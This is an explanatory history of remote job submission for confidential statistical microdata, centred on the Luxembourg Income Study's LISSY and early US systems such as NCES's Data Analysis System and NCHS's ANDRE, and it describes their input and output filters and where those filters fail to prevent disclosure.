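# Remote job submission for confidential microdata, from LISSY to the present

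## Why data holders began to run researchers' programs for them

Remote execution, also known as remote job submission, lets researchers analyse confidential records that they never see. Researchers write a program and send it to the organisation that holds the data, which runs it on its own computers, checks the results and sends them back. Statistical agencies and data archives have worked this way since the 1980s, starting with LISSY, the system of the Luxembourg Income Study, an archive of household income surveys from many countries. AI laboratories face a similar choice when outsiders want to run code on checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

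### What a record gives away

The confidential records are microdata, which have one row per person, household or firm. Eurostat (2024), the European Union's statistical office, defines them as the units from which it compiles aggregate statistics. If a published table shows the average income of farmers in a region, the microdata behind it have a row for each farmer, with income, age, schooling, number of children and any other survey answers.

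People can often be identified in data even after their names are deleted. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) separates identifiers, such as a passport number, which point to one person on their own, from quasi-identifiers, such as sex and birth date, which may do so in combination. It cites an estimate that five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used those three facts to pick out the medical data of the governor of Massachusetts. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) credits her work with making this kind of matching famous.

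People are easier to re-identify when a dataset has more columns. The same three researchers had earlier estimated, in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. That figure comes from a statistical model, and an attacker would have to know all 15 facts about the target, which a stranger seldom does but a former spouse might.

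Statisticians say that disclosure has occurred when someone learns something about an identifiable person or firm from a released result. This can happen without anyone finding that person's or firm's row in the data. If a table shows that every surgeon in a town earns above a certain sum, anyone who knows a surgeon there learns something about that surgeon's income. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Union's data protection board, therefore set three tests for anonymous data. No unique combination of values may isolate one person's record, no record may be linkable to another about the same person, and the data may not support any specific and meaningful inference.

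Publishing only a few coarse tables and withholding the records would avoid most of this trouble, but it would limit researchers to the questions the compilers had in mind. The National Research Council's *The Changed Landscape* (2005), on access to American government data, gives the example of predicting how a change in the Social Security age would affect retirement in different occupations and regions. This requires many facts about each person, often over several years. The agencies lack the money to do all such work themselves, and may avoid policy questions to protect their reputation for objectivity.

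Data holders also have their own interest in letting outsiders in. *Access Methods for United States Microdata* (Weinberg, Abowd and colleagues, 2007), written mostly from inside the US Census Bureau, argues that the Bureau can best check its data by letting skilled users analyze the records under controlled conditions. Every row reflects many decisions about definitions, coding and editing, and the bad decisions come to light only when someone attempts serious analysis.

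But statistical offices also have to keep their promise of confidentiality. People who worry about privacy cooperate less with government surveys, and in one survey that the National Research Council cited, fewer than half of the public thought they could trust the census's promise. A leak would make people less willing to answer future surveys. The features that make a file valuable to researchers (fine geography, repeated interviews with the same people, unaltered figures for very high incomes) also make its rows easy to match to individuals.

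### Five ways of giving access

The oldest compromise is the public-use file, which an office alters before releasing it to anyone who wants it. Staff drop variables, group the highest incomes into one category, add random noise, swap values between records and make locations less precise. Researchers can see every row that remains. The office cannot recall the file, so it must rely on these alterations to prevent identification even if someone matches the records with databases that appear later. Weinberg and colleagues noted that agencies put less and less into these files as the internet made matching easier, and that they had rarely released any on businesses.

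Under a licence, the researcher receives the detailed file and keeps it at their own institution, subject to a security plan and, usually, unannounced inspections. The office must trust people and computers it does not control. The US National Center for Education Statistics issued nearly 500 licences in the 1990s, and according to the National Academies' *Current Agency and Organization Practices*, its inspections found numerous violations, such as failures to report staff changes, but no known disclosures. A leak could still have gone unnoticed.

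A research data centre is a supervised room where approved researchers work on the detailed records, ideally on computers with no internet connection, and staff check whatever leaves. The office must trust visitors not to disclose what they remember. At the Census Bureau's centres, a visitor who does so can be fined up to $250,000 and imprisoned for up to five years. Researchers must also travel to the centre and wait for approval, which took an average of seven months for an economics project, according to a figure cited by the National Research Council.

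With remote execution, the researcher sees documentation, a practice dataset and checked results, but never the real records. The data holder therefore depends less on trust in the researcher and more on its own checks. The National Academies attribute the protection mainly to automated screening and to the vigilance of the staff who review output.

A remote desktop brings the research data centre to the researcher's own office. Only pictures of the screen cross the connection, and staff still check results before releasing them. But the researcher can read the records, so the office must trust whoever is sitting at the monitor. Many users prefer it all the same, because they can try one model after another without waiting. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. "Remote access" means remote execution in some American papers and a remote desktop in some European ones.)

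Remote execution gives the statistical office more output to check than a research data centre or a remote desktop does. In those settings, a researcher can discard ten failed models and ask for a check on only the eleventh. Under remote execution, the researcher cannot tell that a result is useless until they receive it, so the office must check all eleven. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a guide for national statistical offices, calls this checking very time-consuming for any office that takes it seriously.

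### One job, from test file to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know how income varies with household size in a small valley, and the tax office has a register of every household there. She starts with a test file, an artificial or sample dataset with the real file's structure, and debugs her program on it at her own desk. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, supplies test files that contain no real values, along with sample code to adapt, according to its *Off-site access Controlled Remote Execution (CRE)*. Testing first matters because jobs that crash through bad programming can still count against the user's quota, as they do at Germany's Institute for Employment Research, according to IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*.

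The researcher logs in and submits the program. The login ties the job to a person who has signed a contract. sdcTools recommends that the researcher's institution sign as well, so that the data holder can ban the whole institution for misconduct.

The program next goes through an input filter, which checks it automatically before it runs. The filter's designers can use either a blocklist, which forbids the listed commands and permits all others, or an allowlist, which permits only the listed commands.

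The obvious candidates for a blocklist are commands that display records. The US National Center for Health Statistics accepted programs for the statistical package SAS but disabled functions such as LIST and PRINT. sdcTools adds a less obvious candidate, printing the residuals of a regression. A residual is the difference between a record's true value and the value the model predicts, so a user who has both the residuals and the predictions can add them together to recover the original values.

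As that example shows, blocklists protect only against the commands that somebody thought of, and a large statistical package has many ways to display a number. They do leave researchers free to use nearly the whole package. With an allowlist, an oversight only stops a harmless command from running, but researchers can't use any method the office has not yet examined. Some American agencies went further and built web tools that offered a fixed menu of tables or models. Weinberg and colleagues reported that these tools returned results within seconds or minutes, with no staff involved.

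The researcher's program asks only for the average income at each household size, and it passes either kind of filter. The office's computer runs it on the real file and produces this table, whose numbers are invented:

| People in household | Number of households | Mean yearly income (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 27,300 |
| 2 | 17 | 41,900 |
| 3 to 5 | 12 | 48,600 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 93,250 |

The last row covers only one household, so its mean of 93,250 is that family's exact income. Anyone who knows the valley can tell which family has six or more members, and can learn its income from the table.

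No command printed a record. A longer blocklist would not have prevented the disclosure unless it banned averages, which would leave little point in running the service. The same line of code would be harmless in a city, where hundreds of large families would share the row. The input filter checks the code before anyone has counted the families in the row, so it treats both cases the same way.

So the office also needs an output filter, which automatically checks or alters the results before they go back. The simplest filter withholds any figure based on fewer than a minimum number of households, such as ten. A minimum of two would be too low, because either household could use its own income to work out the other's. Rowland's *An Examination of Monitored, Remote Microdata Access Systems* (2003) reports that Statistics Canada applied this type of rule to the statistics and table cells it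 returned.

Minimum counts should be applied to unweighted cases, because surveys usually weight each answer to stand for many similar households. A table may report 900 households based on a single interview. The German statistical offices therefore require the unweighted number of cases beside every result, as sdcTools describes. Even an unweighted count gives too little protection when one member of a group is much larger than the others. If ten firms share a cell and one of them has nearly all the sales, the total is a good estimate of that firm's sales. For sums in economic and tax statistics, the German rules therefore also require that the checkers receive the two largest individual values. A minimum count also can't protect a maximum, which is one record's value however large the group.

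Some offices add manual review, in which a member of staff reads the program or its results before release. The reviewer may apply fixed rules or weigh the whole context of the result. According to sdcTools, a mostly manual check is inefficient and prone to mistakes, but staff can approve part of the output from a risky procedure where an automatic system would block the procedure altogether. Review also lengthens the wait between submitting a job and receiving its result. In the systems that Weinberg and colleagues surveyed, results for programs sent by email came back within minutes or days, depending on the size of the program and how much staff had to do.

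Finally, the system logs the job. Staff use the log to judge whether their rules are adequate and to look for risks that the checks on individual jobs missed.

### Results that disclose only in combination

The most important of those risks is complementary disclosure, which arises only when someone combines several released results. Each result may satisfy every rule and reveal nothing about anyone by itself. The researcher who receives them may intend no harm, and the results may have gone to different people in different years.

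In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues used 34 of the 180 table sets published from that census to rebuild individual records showing census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They found that in 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker using only published data could verify that every rebuilt record was correct. Some census blocks have only one resident. Other specialists dispute how much such a reconstruction reveals, and some consider it no better than guessing. The rebuilt records carry no names, and the census tables were far more numerous and detailed than anything a typical researcher requests. However, the Bureau chose its tables in advance and could have studied them together, while an office that offers remote execution lets users choose the results one job at a time.

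Gomatam and colleagues (2003) had already warned that servers that return only analyses still carry a risk of disclosure, especially when several queries interact. The National Research Council similarly concluded from Rowland's survey that working systems seemed to protect well against direct disclosure but not against complementary disclosure. Four years after the survey, Weinberg and colleagues still knew of no comprehensive mechanism to prevent complementary disclosure, and suggested that automating one might be too difficult and expensive.

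## LISSY, 1983 to the present

### Surveys that came with conditions

The Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) began in 1983 as an attempt to compare household incomes across countries. According to Gornick's *Luxembourg Income Study* (2014), the founders were the American economist Timothy Smeeding, the American sociologist Lee Rainwater and the Luxembourgish psychologist Gaston Schaber. They started with seven countries. Definitions of income and of a household varied from survey to survey, so LIS staff recoded every file into a common set of variables, a process they call harmonisation. A researcher comparing poverty in Sweden and the United States could then use the same variable name for both and expect it to mean roughly the same thing.

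The terms of use also differed. Smeeding (2002), in *The LIS/LES Project*, recalled that in the early 1980s only a handful of countries let even their own university researchers use household income records. Some governments, such as Sweden's and Finland's, were concerned about data protection. Others, including Canada's, Australia's and the United Kingdom's, sold their data to recover costs, and presumably did not want a foreign archive giving it away. LIS asks each country for permission to keep the original file so that staff can correct errors that users find later. If the country refuses, LIS sends the file back.

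By Smeeding's account, Luxembourg had the strictest data protection and confidentiality laws in the OECD, and LIS could assure its suppliers that nobody would distribute their records outside the country. The records sat on the Luxembourg government's own computers. This satisfied the statistical offices, but researchers would have had to travel to Luxembourg for every analysis, and few were likely to do that regularly. Remote execution let them run analyses from elsewhere while the records stayed in Luxembourg.

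Coder (2000) gives the same reason in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study*. Researchers may use the data only through the remote system because many countries supplied their files on condition that nobody redistribute or copy them. LIS had promised that the files would stay where they were, so LISSY's checks aim mainly to stop records from leaving. LISSY has never had many checks to catch an average that happens to reveal one family's income.

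Smeeding notes that countries often capped the highest incomes or removed geographic detail before they let LIS offer a file to researchers. The data that LISSY protects are therefore often somewhat less detailed than the originals, and a few of the datasets (the American Current Population Survey, for instance) also exist as public-use files.

Even so, some data holders did not take part. In 1994 LIS started a sister project, the Luxembourg Employment Study, with labour force surveys. These surveys have large samples and describe people's jobs in detail, and several countries did not allow the data to leave the country. When Smeeding wrote, the employment database covered 16 countries and the income database covered 26. LIS had also spent five years negotiating with Eurostat for its European household panel, and only Austria and Ireland had sent their national files. Smeeding told statistical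 offices that they could offer data through LIS with "no risk" to the confidentiality of respondents. That claim is too strong for any system that lets outside users write their own programs, and the offices that held back evidently did not believe it.

### From diskettes to a web page

Researchers first sent their programs on diskettes, according to Rowland. LIS ran each program and sent the diskette back with the results. If the diskettes travelled by post, a researcher who misspelt a variable name would have had to mail a corrected program and wait again. In 1987 LIS switched to email over EARN and BITNET, linked academic networks in Europe and America that many universities used before they had the internet. The fourth version of LISSY used ordinary internet email. Researchers later submitted jobs through a Java application, which LIS replaced in May 2020 with an interface that runs entirely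 in a web browser (LIS 2020).

Sources disagree about when LISSY started, mostly because they are dating different things. The founders set up LIS in 1983, which is also the year Rowland gives for the diskettes. According to Smeeding, LIS began operating the system behind its remote access network in 1987, and researchers around the world began to use the data. Gornick says only that LISSY was developed and launched between 1983 and 2002, when LIS was a division of a larger research institute.

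The safer date for the start of remote execution as a working service is 1987. Rowland's date of 1983 would mean that LIS served outside users in the year it was founded, when it had barely collected any surveys. Some programs may well have been sent on diskettes that early, perhaps among the founders' collaborators. But Smeeding describes a period, ended by email, when researchers could use the data only by going to Luxembourg.

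In *The Luxembourg Income Study*, a set of slides for the project's fortieth anniversary, Smeeding (2023) called remote access "the key to LIS user growth" and named Marc Cigrang and John Coder beside "Lissy".

### The Post Office

At the centre of LISSY is a mail router called the Post Office. Rowland quotes a description of it from 2003 by Cigrang and a co-author, Schouten. (The two also used LISSY as the worked example in *Remote Access Systems for Statistical Analysis of Microdata*, a Statistics Netherlands discussion paper on what such systems can and can't do.) A job went through these steps:

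1. The Post Office fetched the researcher's email from the mail server and established who had sent it.
2. It scanned the program for illegal commands, and then for sequences or combinations of commands and variables that LIS did not allow. If it found any, it returned the program to the sender with an error message that explained the violation.
3. It sent the remaining programs to batch machines, computers that work through a queue of jobs with nobody at the keyboard.
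4. Once a program had run, the Post Office examined the size and the contents of the output file.
5. It emailed acceptable results to the address that the researcher had registered. It put suspicious output in a queue, where a member of staff read it before deciding whether to release it.

LISSY had an input filter, an output filter and manual review. Staff reviewed a job only if the output filter had raised an alarm, which made the system fast because most researchers never had to wait for a person.

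The registered address in the last step is a small safeguard that LIS kept after the move to the web. Researchers now read their results in a browser, but LIS still emails the output of every job to the registered address, for what LIS's *Job Submission* calls security reasons. An intruder with a stolen password could still submit jobs, but the account's owner would receive the results and might notice.

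LIS has since changed what happens at the second step. In 2003, LISSY immediately returned any program that contained an illegal command, with an explanation. According to the LIS help page, LISSY now moves any job that looks suspicious to a secure area for staff to check and sends the researcher the message "set for review". The older rule took no staff time and helped honest users correct their mistakes, but it would also have helped a dishonest user learn exactly where the filter's limits were. The newer rule reveals less about the filter and lets staff approve harmless programs that the filter flagged, but the review causes delay. LIS says only that it could take some time, and asks researchers not to resubmit the job in the meantime.

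Like the other systems Rowland surveyed, LISSY had no check for complementary disclosure. Cigrang and Schouten had looked into adding one and concluded that fully evaluating multiple queries might be too complex, slow or restrictive to implement.

### Commands that trip the filter

LISSY uses a blocklist. Rowland reported that LIS allowed every type of analysis except extracts, meaning copies of the records themselves. LIS currently tells researchers to keep the following out of their programs:

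| What the command does | SAS | SPSS | Stata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows records | print | print | list |
| Reads, finds or deletes files | | | type, dir, ls, pwd, cd, erase, rm, rmdir |
| Helps to reach the operating system | NOXWAIT, NOXSYNC | | |

The Stata commands in the middle row work with files and folders rather than analyse data. `type` displays the contents of a file, `dir` and `ls` list the files in a folder, `pwd` and `cd` show and change Stata's working folder, and the other three delete files or folders. Researchers use them all the time on personal computers, but on LISSY they would let a user explore or damage the machine that holds the data.

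The SAS command X passes a line of text to the operating system to carry out, so a SAS program can use it to start other software. The options NOXWAIT and NOXSYNC control whether SAS waits for that software to finish. Calculating a poverty rate doesn't require them, so their presence suggests that the program is about to run something outside SAS. X itself is missing from the published list. Perhaps LIS blocks it in some other way, since a scan for the letter x alone would flag a large share of submitted programs.

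The published list is therefore a guide for users and probably not the whole filter. LIS also tells users to avoid any syntax, in any language, that could print variables. Stata's basic `summarize` command is not on the list, although it reports a variable's smallest and largest values along with its mean. The countries' own caps on high incomes in their data protect the largest value more than LISSY does.

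LIS also bans frequencies of continuous variables. A frequency table lists each value of a variable and the number of records that have it. This is harmless for household size, since a thousand households may have two people. But hardly any two households have exactly the same income to the nearest euro, so a frequency table of income would have thousands of lines, nearly all with a count of one, and would be a sorted copy of the income column.

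A list of forbidden words cannot enforce this rule, because the same command is allowed for one variable and forbidden for another. The filter has to check the command and the variable together, which is presumably why the Post Office searched for combinations. But a researcher can copy income into a new variable with an unrelated name and request its frequencies. The program would then look like any other, and the income frequencies would be visible only in the output.

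LISSY withholds a listing (the file of results) if it is excessively long, with a message such as "handling listing" or "job has been automatically killed". LIS mostly presents this limit as a way to manage traffic. It advises researchers to split long programs into shorter ones, combine fewer datasets in one run, and suppress the commentary that SAS and Stata add to their results. The limit also helps protect confidentiality, because printing a whole column of a survey produces a very long listing, but it doesn't stop someone from printing ten rows.

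LIS added R as its fourth statistical package in December 2015, as it announced in *A fourth statistical package now offered*. R needed its own rules because a line containing only a dataset's name displays the dataset, so LIS could not prevent this by blocking a command. Instead, researchers must load data with a special function, `read.LIS`, and LIS has also changed the syntax for producing output, again citing its security procedures. The help page lists no banned commands for R.

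Researchers sometimes want to add a file of their own, such as regional unemployment rates to analyze alongside the incomes. LIS did not accommodate this in 2003, but researchers can now email the file to the support staff, who review it before making it available. The review is sensible because a researcher could try to match a file of known people against the survey.

Users who break any of these rules can lose access. LIS warns that anyone who tries to view, examine or print individual records of persons or households may lose the right to use LISSY.

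### A job from alias to result

Suppose a researcher wants the mean disposable income of households in Luxembourg in 2010, by size, for households of up to four people. In Stata the job needs only three lines:

```
use $lu10h, clear
keep if nhhmem <= 4
tabstat dhi [aweight=hpopwgt], by(nhhmem) statistics(mean n) nototal
```

The first line opens the data. `lu10h` is an alias, a short name for a file. `lu` is the country code for Luxembourg, `10` is the year, and `h` means the household file (`p` would mean the person file). In Stata, a dollar sign before a name inserts the text stored under that name, so LISSY can fill in the file's full location when the job runs, and the researcher never has to know it. SAS users write `&lu10h`, SPSS users write the alias with no prefix, and R users write `read.LIS("lu10h")`.

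The second line keeps households with four or fewer members. The third uses the survey weights to calculate the mean of `dhi`, disposable household income, for each household size, and also outputs the unweighted number of cases.

The researcher pastes the program into the browser and submits it. None of its commands is on the blocklist, so it runs, and the output is short. A few minutes later this comes back (the figures are invented):

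| nhhmem | mean | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,180 | 1,402 |
| 2 | 55,730 | 1,377 |
| 3 | 66,240 | 846 |
| 4 | 74,910 | 829 |

These figures reveal nothing about a particular family. But if the second line were `keep if nhhmem == 11`, the same commands could return a single household's income. Neither the job guide nor the help page states a minimum number of cases for researchers to respect. LISSY's check of the output's contents might or might not catch the single case.

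The danger is smaller than it was in the tax register of a small valley. Most LIS files are surveys, so a neighbour who finds a family of eleven in the Luxembourg data cannot be sure it is the one they know. Many files also lack the detailed geography that would narrow the search. LIS can keep its output rules loose partly because the countries removed information from the files before sending them. An archive that applied LISSY's filters to a complete register would get much less protection from them.

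### Vetting the researchers

Besides the filters, LISSY relies on agreements with its users. In 2003, Rowland reports, a researcher had to submit a research proposal and sign a contract and a confidentiality pledge before sending the first program. Smeeding summarizes the pledge as a promise to respect survey respondents' privacy and use the data only for research. Most users were academics, whose careers were at risk if they broke it.

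To join, researchers also had to come from a country that paid LIS an annual fee, though they paid nothing themselves. Some users now pay an individual fee.

Each LIS registration expires at the end of the calendar year, and on the last day of December LIS (2025) reminded users to renew for 2026. Renewal involves little checking. Most users fill in a two-minute online form and the renewal takes effect the same day, but staff handle the cases of people who pay individually or have temporary access. The yearly deadline still improves security by removing the accounts of people who have changed jobs or lost interest, since old accounts with forgotten passwords are a common way for intruders to get into computer systems.

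These arrangements complement a blocklist. An automatic scan is good at catching careless people, who type `list` out of habit when they open a new file, but much worse at catching someone who studies the rules and writes around them. LIS relies on the pledge, the logs and the threat of exclusion to deal with such a person, and all three require it to know who the person is.

### Speed and use

LISSY has been quick since the first published figures. Smeeding, citing Coder's work from 2000, reported that more than 95% of jobs came back within 15 minutes and 60% in less than five. The system ran 24 hours a day, all year. LIS now says that results usually arrive within a couple of minutes, although large or complex jobs and those sent at busy times take longer. These times may not hold for jobs that go to manual review.

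The best count of LISSY's use, reported by Rowland, covers January 2001 to June 2003. In that period, an average of 213 users a year submitted 36,280 programs a year, which is about 170 programs per user, or nearly 100 a day in total. Researchers in the United States sent 10,047 programs a year, or 28%, and Britain and Germany were the next heaviest users. At about the same time, Smeeding wrote of more than 400 users in 30 countries, a number that probably includes people who had registered but sent nothing that year.

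Some of those 36,280 programs must have been corrections to earlier ones, so the figure is not a count of finished analyses. Researchers who can't see the data have to send one job to find out whether a variable has missing values, another to correct a mistyped name, and perhaps a dozen more before a regression looks right.

LISSY handled too many jobs for LIS to have had people read everything. At five minutes each, checking 36,280 results would take about 3,000 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs. LIS had one full-time person on its help desk, who also had to answer questions. At Statistics Canada, staff ran the programs and reviewed the results by hand, but its most heavily used survey received an average of 99 programs a month in 2001, as many as LISSY handled in a day.

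The LIS working paper series gives a rough idea of the research produced with LISSY. It grew from about six papers a year in 1985 to more than 45 in 2002, and by 2003 it held roughly 350, four fifths of them on poverty and income inequality. Smeeding counted 856 by May 2023, including papers based on a newer database of household wealth. The average over those two decades was therefore about 25 papers a year, below the 2002 rate. This does not necessarily mean that use of LISSY has declined, since many researchers now publish elsewhere.

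More recent evidence about use is indirect. LIS (2025) announced the current version of the system that November and mentioned changes to the internal architecture to cope with higher job volumes, but gave no number of jobs or users. The collection has grown since Rowland counted 66 surveys from 25 countries. The databases now cover nearly 1,000 studies from more than 50 countries, according to ADR UK's *Luxembourg Income Study joins the SafePod Network* (2025), an announcement from a British programme that funds secure access to data.

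By 2000, Smeeding admitted, what had been revolutionary in 1983 was "by some standards" backward. Researchers could obtain many countries' surveys directly, though not in harmonised form, and work on them at their own desks. They pressed LIS to release its files too, but most of the countries still forbade it. LISSY survived because the data suppliers' conditions left no alternative and because nobody else offered comparable data from so many countries.

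Keeping all the data in one place also makes published work harder to check, because LIS revises its datasets from time to time and researchers have no copies of earlier versions to go back to. Since mid-2019, LIS has therefore archived the versions it replaces. Journal reviewers and researchers replicating a published result can apply to run programs on an old version for up to two weeks.

### Graphs, local testing and LISSY 10.0

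LISSY returned only text until the May 2020 upgrade added graphs, which researchers can view in the browser and download as images. The LIS help page still describes plain text as the only kind of output. Images are harder to filter than text because a program can fairly easily search text for long columns of numbers, but an image of the same numbers contains no digits to search for.

LIS's own sample code shows how this can matter. The Stata example in LIS's job guide draws only a fitted line showing how wages change with schooling, which reveals nobody's wage. The R example uses the same 2010 Luxembourg data but begins with `plot(edyrs, pi11)`, which draws a point for each person showing their years of education and wage. If the wage axis ran to €200,000 and took up 800 of the image's 1,000 vertical pixels, anyone could read a person's wage off the graph to within a few hundred euros.

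This leak is small, because each point shows only the wage and years of schooling of an unnamed person in a survey, and hardly anyone could be recognised from those. But a scatter plot still displays individual records, which the blocklist exists to prevent. Whoever wrote the example was probably thinking about how to save a picture.

LIS has put more visible effort into reducing the number of jobs that fail. It has long offered test files, which it calls sample files, and warns users not to draw conclusions from them. In September 2023 it released a first trial version of lissyrtools, a package of R functions for LIS users' most common calculations. Espasa Reig (2023) introduced the package in *The 'lissyrtools' R package V0.1*. A researcher could use it to load a series of surveys, merge the household and person files, adjust incomes for prices and household size, and calculate an index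 of inequality in a few lines of code.

That early version worked both in LISSY and on a researcher's own computer, but not with identical code. The LIS documentation gives one function for reading files in LISSY and another for reading them locally, and the two expect different file name formats. A researcher who had tested a program locally therefore had to edit it before submitting it, which could introduce new errors.

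Version 0.2.0, released in June 2025, includes sample datasets. LIS's *Major Update* explains that researchers can develop and test a complete program on their own machines, using a modern code editor, and submit it only when it works. They can also look up which countries and years are available, and how each country codes a variable, without sending a job. A new function, `lissyuse()`, loads the harmonised data and merges the household and person files in one line of code.

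Local testing can't find every problem, because a small artificial sample may lack the rare category or strange missing value that stops a program on the real file. But it lets users fix typing errors before they submit a job, which avoids much of the waiting that makes remote execution tiresome.

The package may also make LISSY safer, though LIS does not advertise it for that purpose. Its main statistical functions return means, counts, percentiles, poverty rates and inequality indices, not individual rows. Researchers who use only these functions because they are convenient are working from something close to an allowlist, although the rest of R remains available to them.

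LISSY 10.0, which LIS announced in November 2025, replaced Stata 16.1 with Stata 19 and R 4.0.5 with R 4.4.2. Researchers can now stop a running job when they spot a mistake, which spares them the wait and frees the machine for someone else. A new icon appears when LISSY has set a job aside for manual review because it might output microdata.

Each new release of Stata or R adds commands, and the blocklist allows them all until LIS staff block them. Staff therefore have to review the new commands at each upgrade, and a jump of three major versions of Stata means a lot to review. The announcement does not mention this work.

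In the same month, according to an ADR UK announcement, LIS began letting accredited researchers in Britain use its data in SafePods, which are standardised secure rooms at universities and research organisations. For most other people, LISSY remains the only way to access the records.

Janet Gornick, who succeeded Smeeding as director in 2006, looked back over the whole period in a keynote at the Atkinson Conference in Oxford in September 2026. Fisher (2026) published a version of the keynote as *Cross-National Inequality Data and Research, 1983–2026: The View from Inside LIS*. A week after the conference, LIS added a trial version of a new household consumption database to LISSY.

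## The first followers, 1987 to 2003

When the National Academies hired Rowland to survey remote access in 2003, LISSY had been taking programs by email for sixteen years and had few imitators. Only three of the eight US federal agencies Rowland asked had a system that let outsiders analyse confidential records remotely. The national offices of Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia had all started theirs since 2001. Most of these systems took ordinary statistical programs, as LISSY did, but they protected the records in different ways.

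### Tables from a locked disc

The oldest American system produced only tables and did not accept programs. In 1987 the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which surveys students and colleges, released its Data Analysis System on CD. The disc contained the survey records, but the software did not let users view them or copy them to a hard drive. This was not yet remote execution, because the data left the agency and anyone with a disc had unlimited time to try to get around the software's restrictions.

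NCES wanted to reach more people than it could license. It had also concluded that a public-use file of its college surveys would need so many alterations that the average analyst would find it useless.

In 1997 NCES put the system on the web. Users downloaded the software, wrote a request for a table and sent it over the internet. About six hours later they could collect the table from a "pick-up bin". A new version in 2003 cut the wait to seconds or minutes. Anyone could use it free of charge, without a contract or a research proposal.

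Since NCES did not know who its users were, it relied entirely on altering the data and filtering the tables to protect confidentiality. Staff altered the records before loading them, concentrating on unusual people, but every answer from every respondent had some chance of being changed. NCES kept the method and the number of changes secret. An output filter then suppressed any cell with fewer than 30 cases, and any row of percentages calculated from fewer than 30.

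Thirty is a high minimum. If a survey of 10,000 students is split by 50 states, ten fields of study and sex, the average cell has ten students, and nearly the whole table comes back blank. Users could regroup the categories until the cells were large enough, but anyone interested in small groups had to get a licence.

Researchers could also calculate some regressions from the system's output, because it included correlation matrices, tables showing how strongly each pair of variables moves together. Suppose grades have a correlation of 0.5 with hours of study and 0.4 with family income, and study and income have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The effect of study on grades with income held constant, in standardised units, is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.42. A user can calculate this from the matrix alone, but not the residuals, which require each student's data.

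In a 1999 survey of NCES's potential customers, 4% had used the system in the previous two years, and 84% of those were satisfied or very satisfied. Some of this demand was compulsory, because NCES required the contractors who wrote certain reports to take every estimate from the system.

### ANDRE edits the program

In April 1998 the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) opened its research data centre and Analytic Data Research by Email (ANDRE). It did so because it had received money to give researchers local detail from the National Survey of Family Growth, which covers marriage, contraception and childbearing. Researchers wrote their own SAS programs and emailed them to ANDRE, which returned the results within a few hours during office hours.

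ANDRE's input filter blocked some commands and rewrote others. Gambhir and Harris (2003), in *NCHS Research Data Center*, a set of slides by two of the centre's staff, listed the forbidden words. Most of them fall into these groups:

| Forbidden in ANDRE | What it does in SAS |
|---|---|
| PRINT, LIST, BROWSE, PUT | Shows records or writes out their values |
| OBS, FIRSTOBS, FIRST., LAST. | Picks out particular rows |
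| IML | Opens a matrix language for writing one's own calculations |
| TABULATE, REPORT, SUMMARY | Produces summaries in layouts the user can vary |
| NOFREQ, NOCUM, NOCOL | Leaves counts or percentages out of a table |

The restriction in the last row was needed because ANDRE's output filter checked counts, and it could not check a count that the researcher had told SAS to leave out. Rowland notes that NCHS restricted some commands partly to make the output easier to scan.

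PROC MEANS, the usual SAS command for averages, prints the number of cases, mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum by default. ANDRE changed the researcher's line to `PROC MEANS n mean std;`, which removed the minimum and maximum and guaranteed that the output filter would have the number of cases. The researcher did not have to correct and resubmit anything.

NCHS also banned macros, with one exception that needed special permission, according to its *Procedures and Costs for Use of the Research Data Center* (2004). A SAS macro generates program text while the program runs. A user could store "pr" and "int" separately and have a macro join them into "print" during the run, so a scanner that checked the email for forbidden words beforehand would miss it.

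Some leaks involved no forbidden command. In an example from the slides, a researcher compares a numeric variable with the letters "ab". SAS can't make this comparison, so it writes an error message to the log of the run, which accompanies the results. It also prints the record it was processing, to help the programmer find the mistake. Each record in this survey was 13,064 characters long, so an ordinary mistake could send a respondent's answers to the researcher by email. ANDRE's software kept the error message and deleted the record.

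### What ANDRE's output filter missed

After the run, ANDRE deleted any line of averages or correlations based on too few cases. By 2004, the minimum was five cases. If a whole analysis used only one person's data, the researcher received only a notice that the values were too low to release. Questionable output went to a staff member.

ANDRE had a separate rule for extreme values. PROC UNIVARIATE, the SAS procedure that describes a variable's distribution, lists the five lowest and five highest values with their row numbers, and ANDRE deleted this list. In Gambhir and Harris's example, however, the highest and lowest values still appear a few lines further up, in a table of percentiles, where SAS labels them 100% and 0%.

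Tables were harder, because their totals can reveal what the filter hides. If a list of categories has a running total and the filter blanks one row, anyone can work out the missing count from the totals above and below it. ANDRE therefore blanked at least two neighbouring rows. In one table in the slides, the running total goes from 6,486 to 6,495 across two blank rows, so a reader can tell that they contain nine people in total but not how many are in each.

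In two-way tables, ANDRE kept the row and column totals, blanked the small cells, and then blanked more cells until no row or column had only one gap. The slides show the result for a table of family size against a code for family relationship. These are the columns with gaps, with the other six sizes added together:

| Relationship code | Family of 2 | Family of 8 | Other sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
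| 3 | 94 | 19 | 2,093 | 2,206 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | 93 | 104 |
| 6 | hidden | hidden | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 95 | 32 | 2,239 | 2,366 |

Every row and column has either no hidden cells or two, so the table passes the rule. But the two hidden cells for families of two must add up to 95 − 94 = 1, so one is 1 and the other is 0. Given the row totals, the hidden cells for families of eight can only be 10 and 3 if the single case is in code 4, or 11 and 2 if it is in code 6.

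So the rule hid four numbers but left only two ways to fill them in. Subtracting from the totals reveals that one respondent is alone in a category, which the minimum of five is supposed to conceal. NCHS staff who checked tables by hand in the research data centre also made the affected row and column totals illegible. This cruder rule works better here because it leaves nothing to subtract from. The example dates from 1999, and NCHS may have tightened the automatic version afterwards.

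### Who used ANDRE, and what became of it

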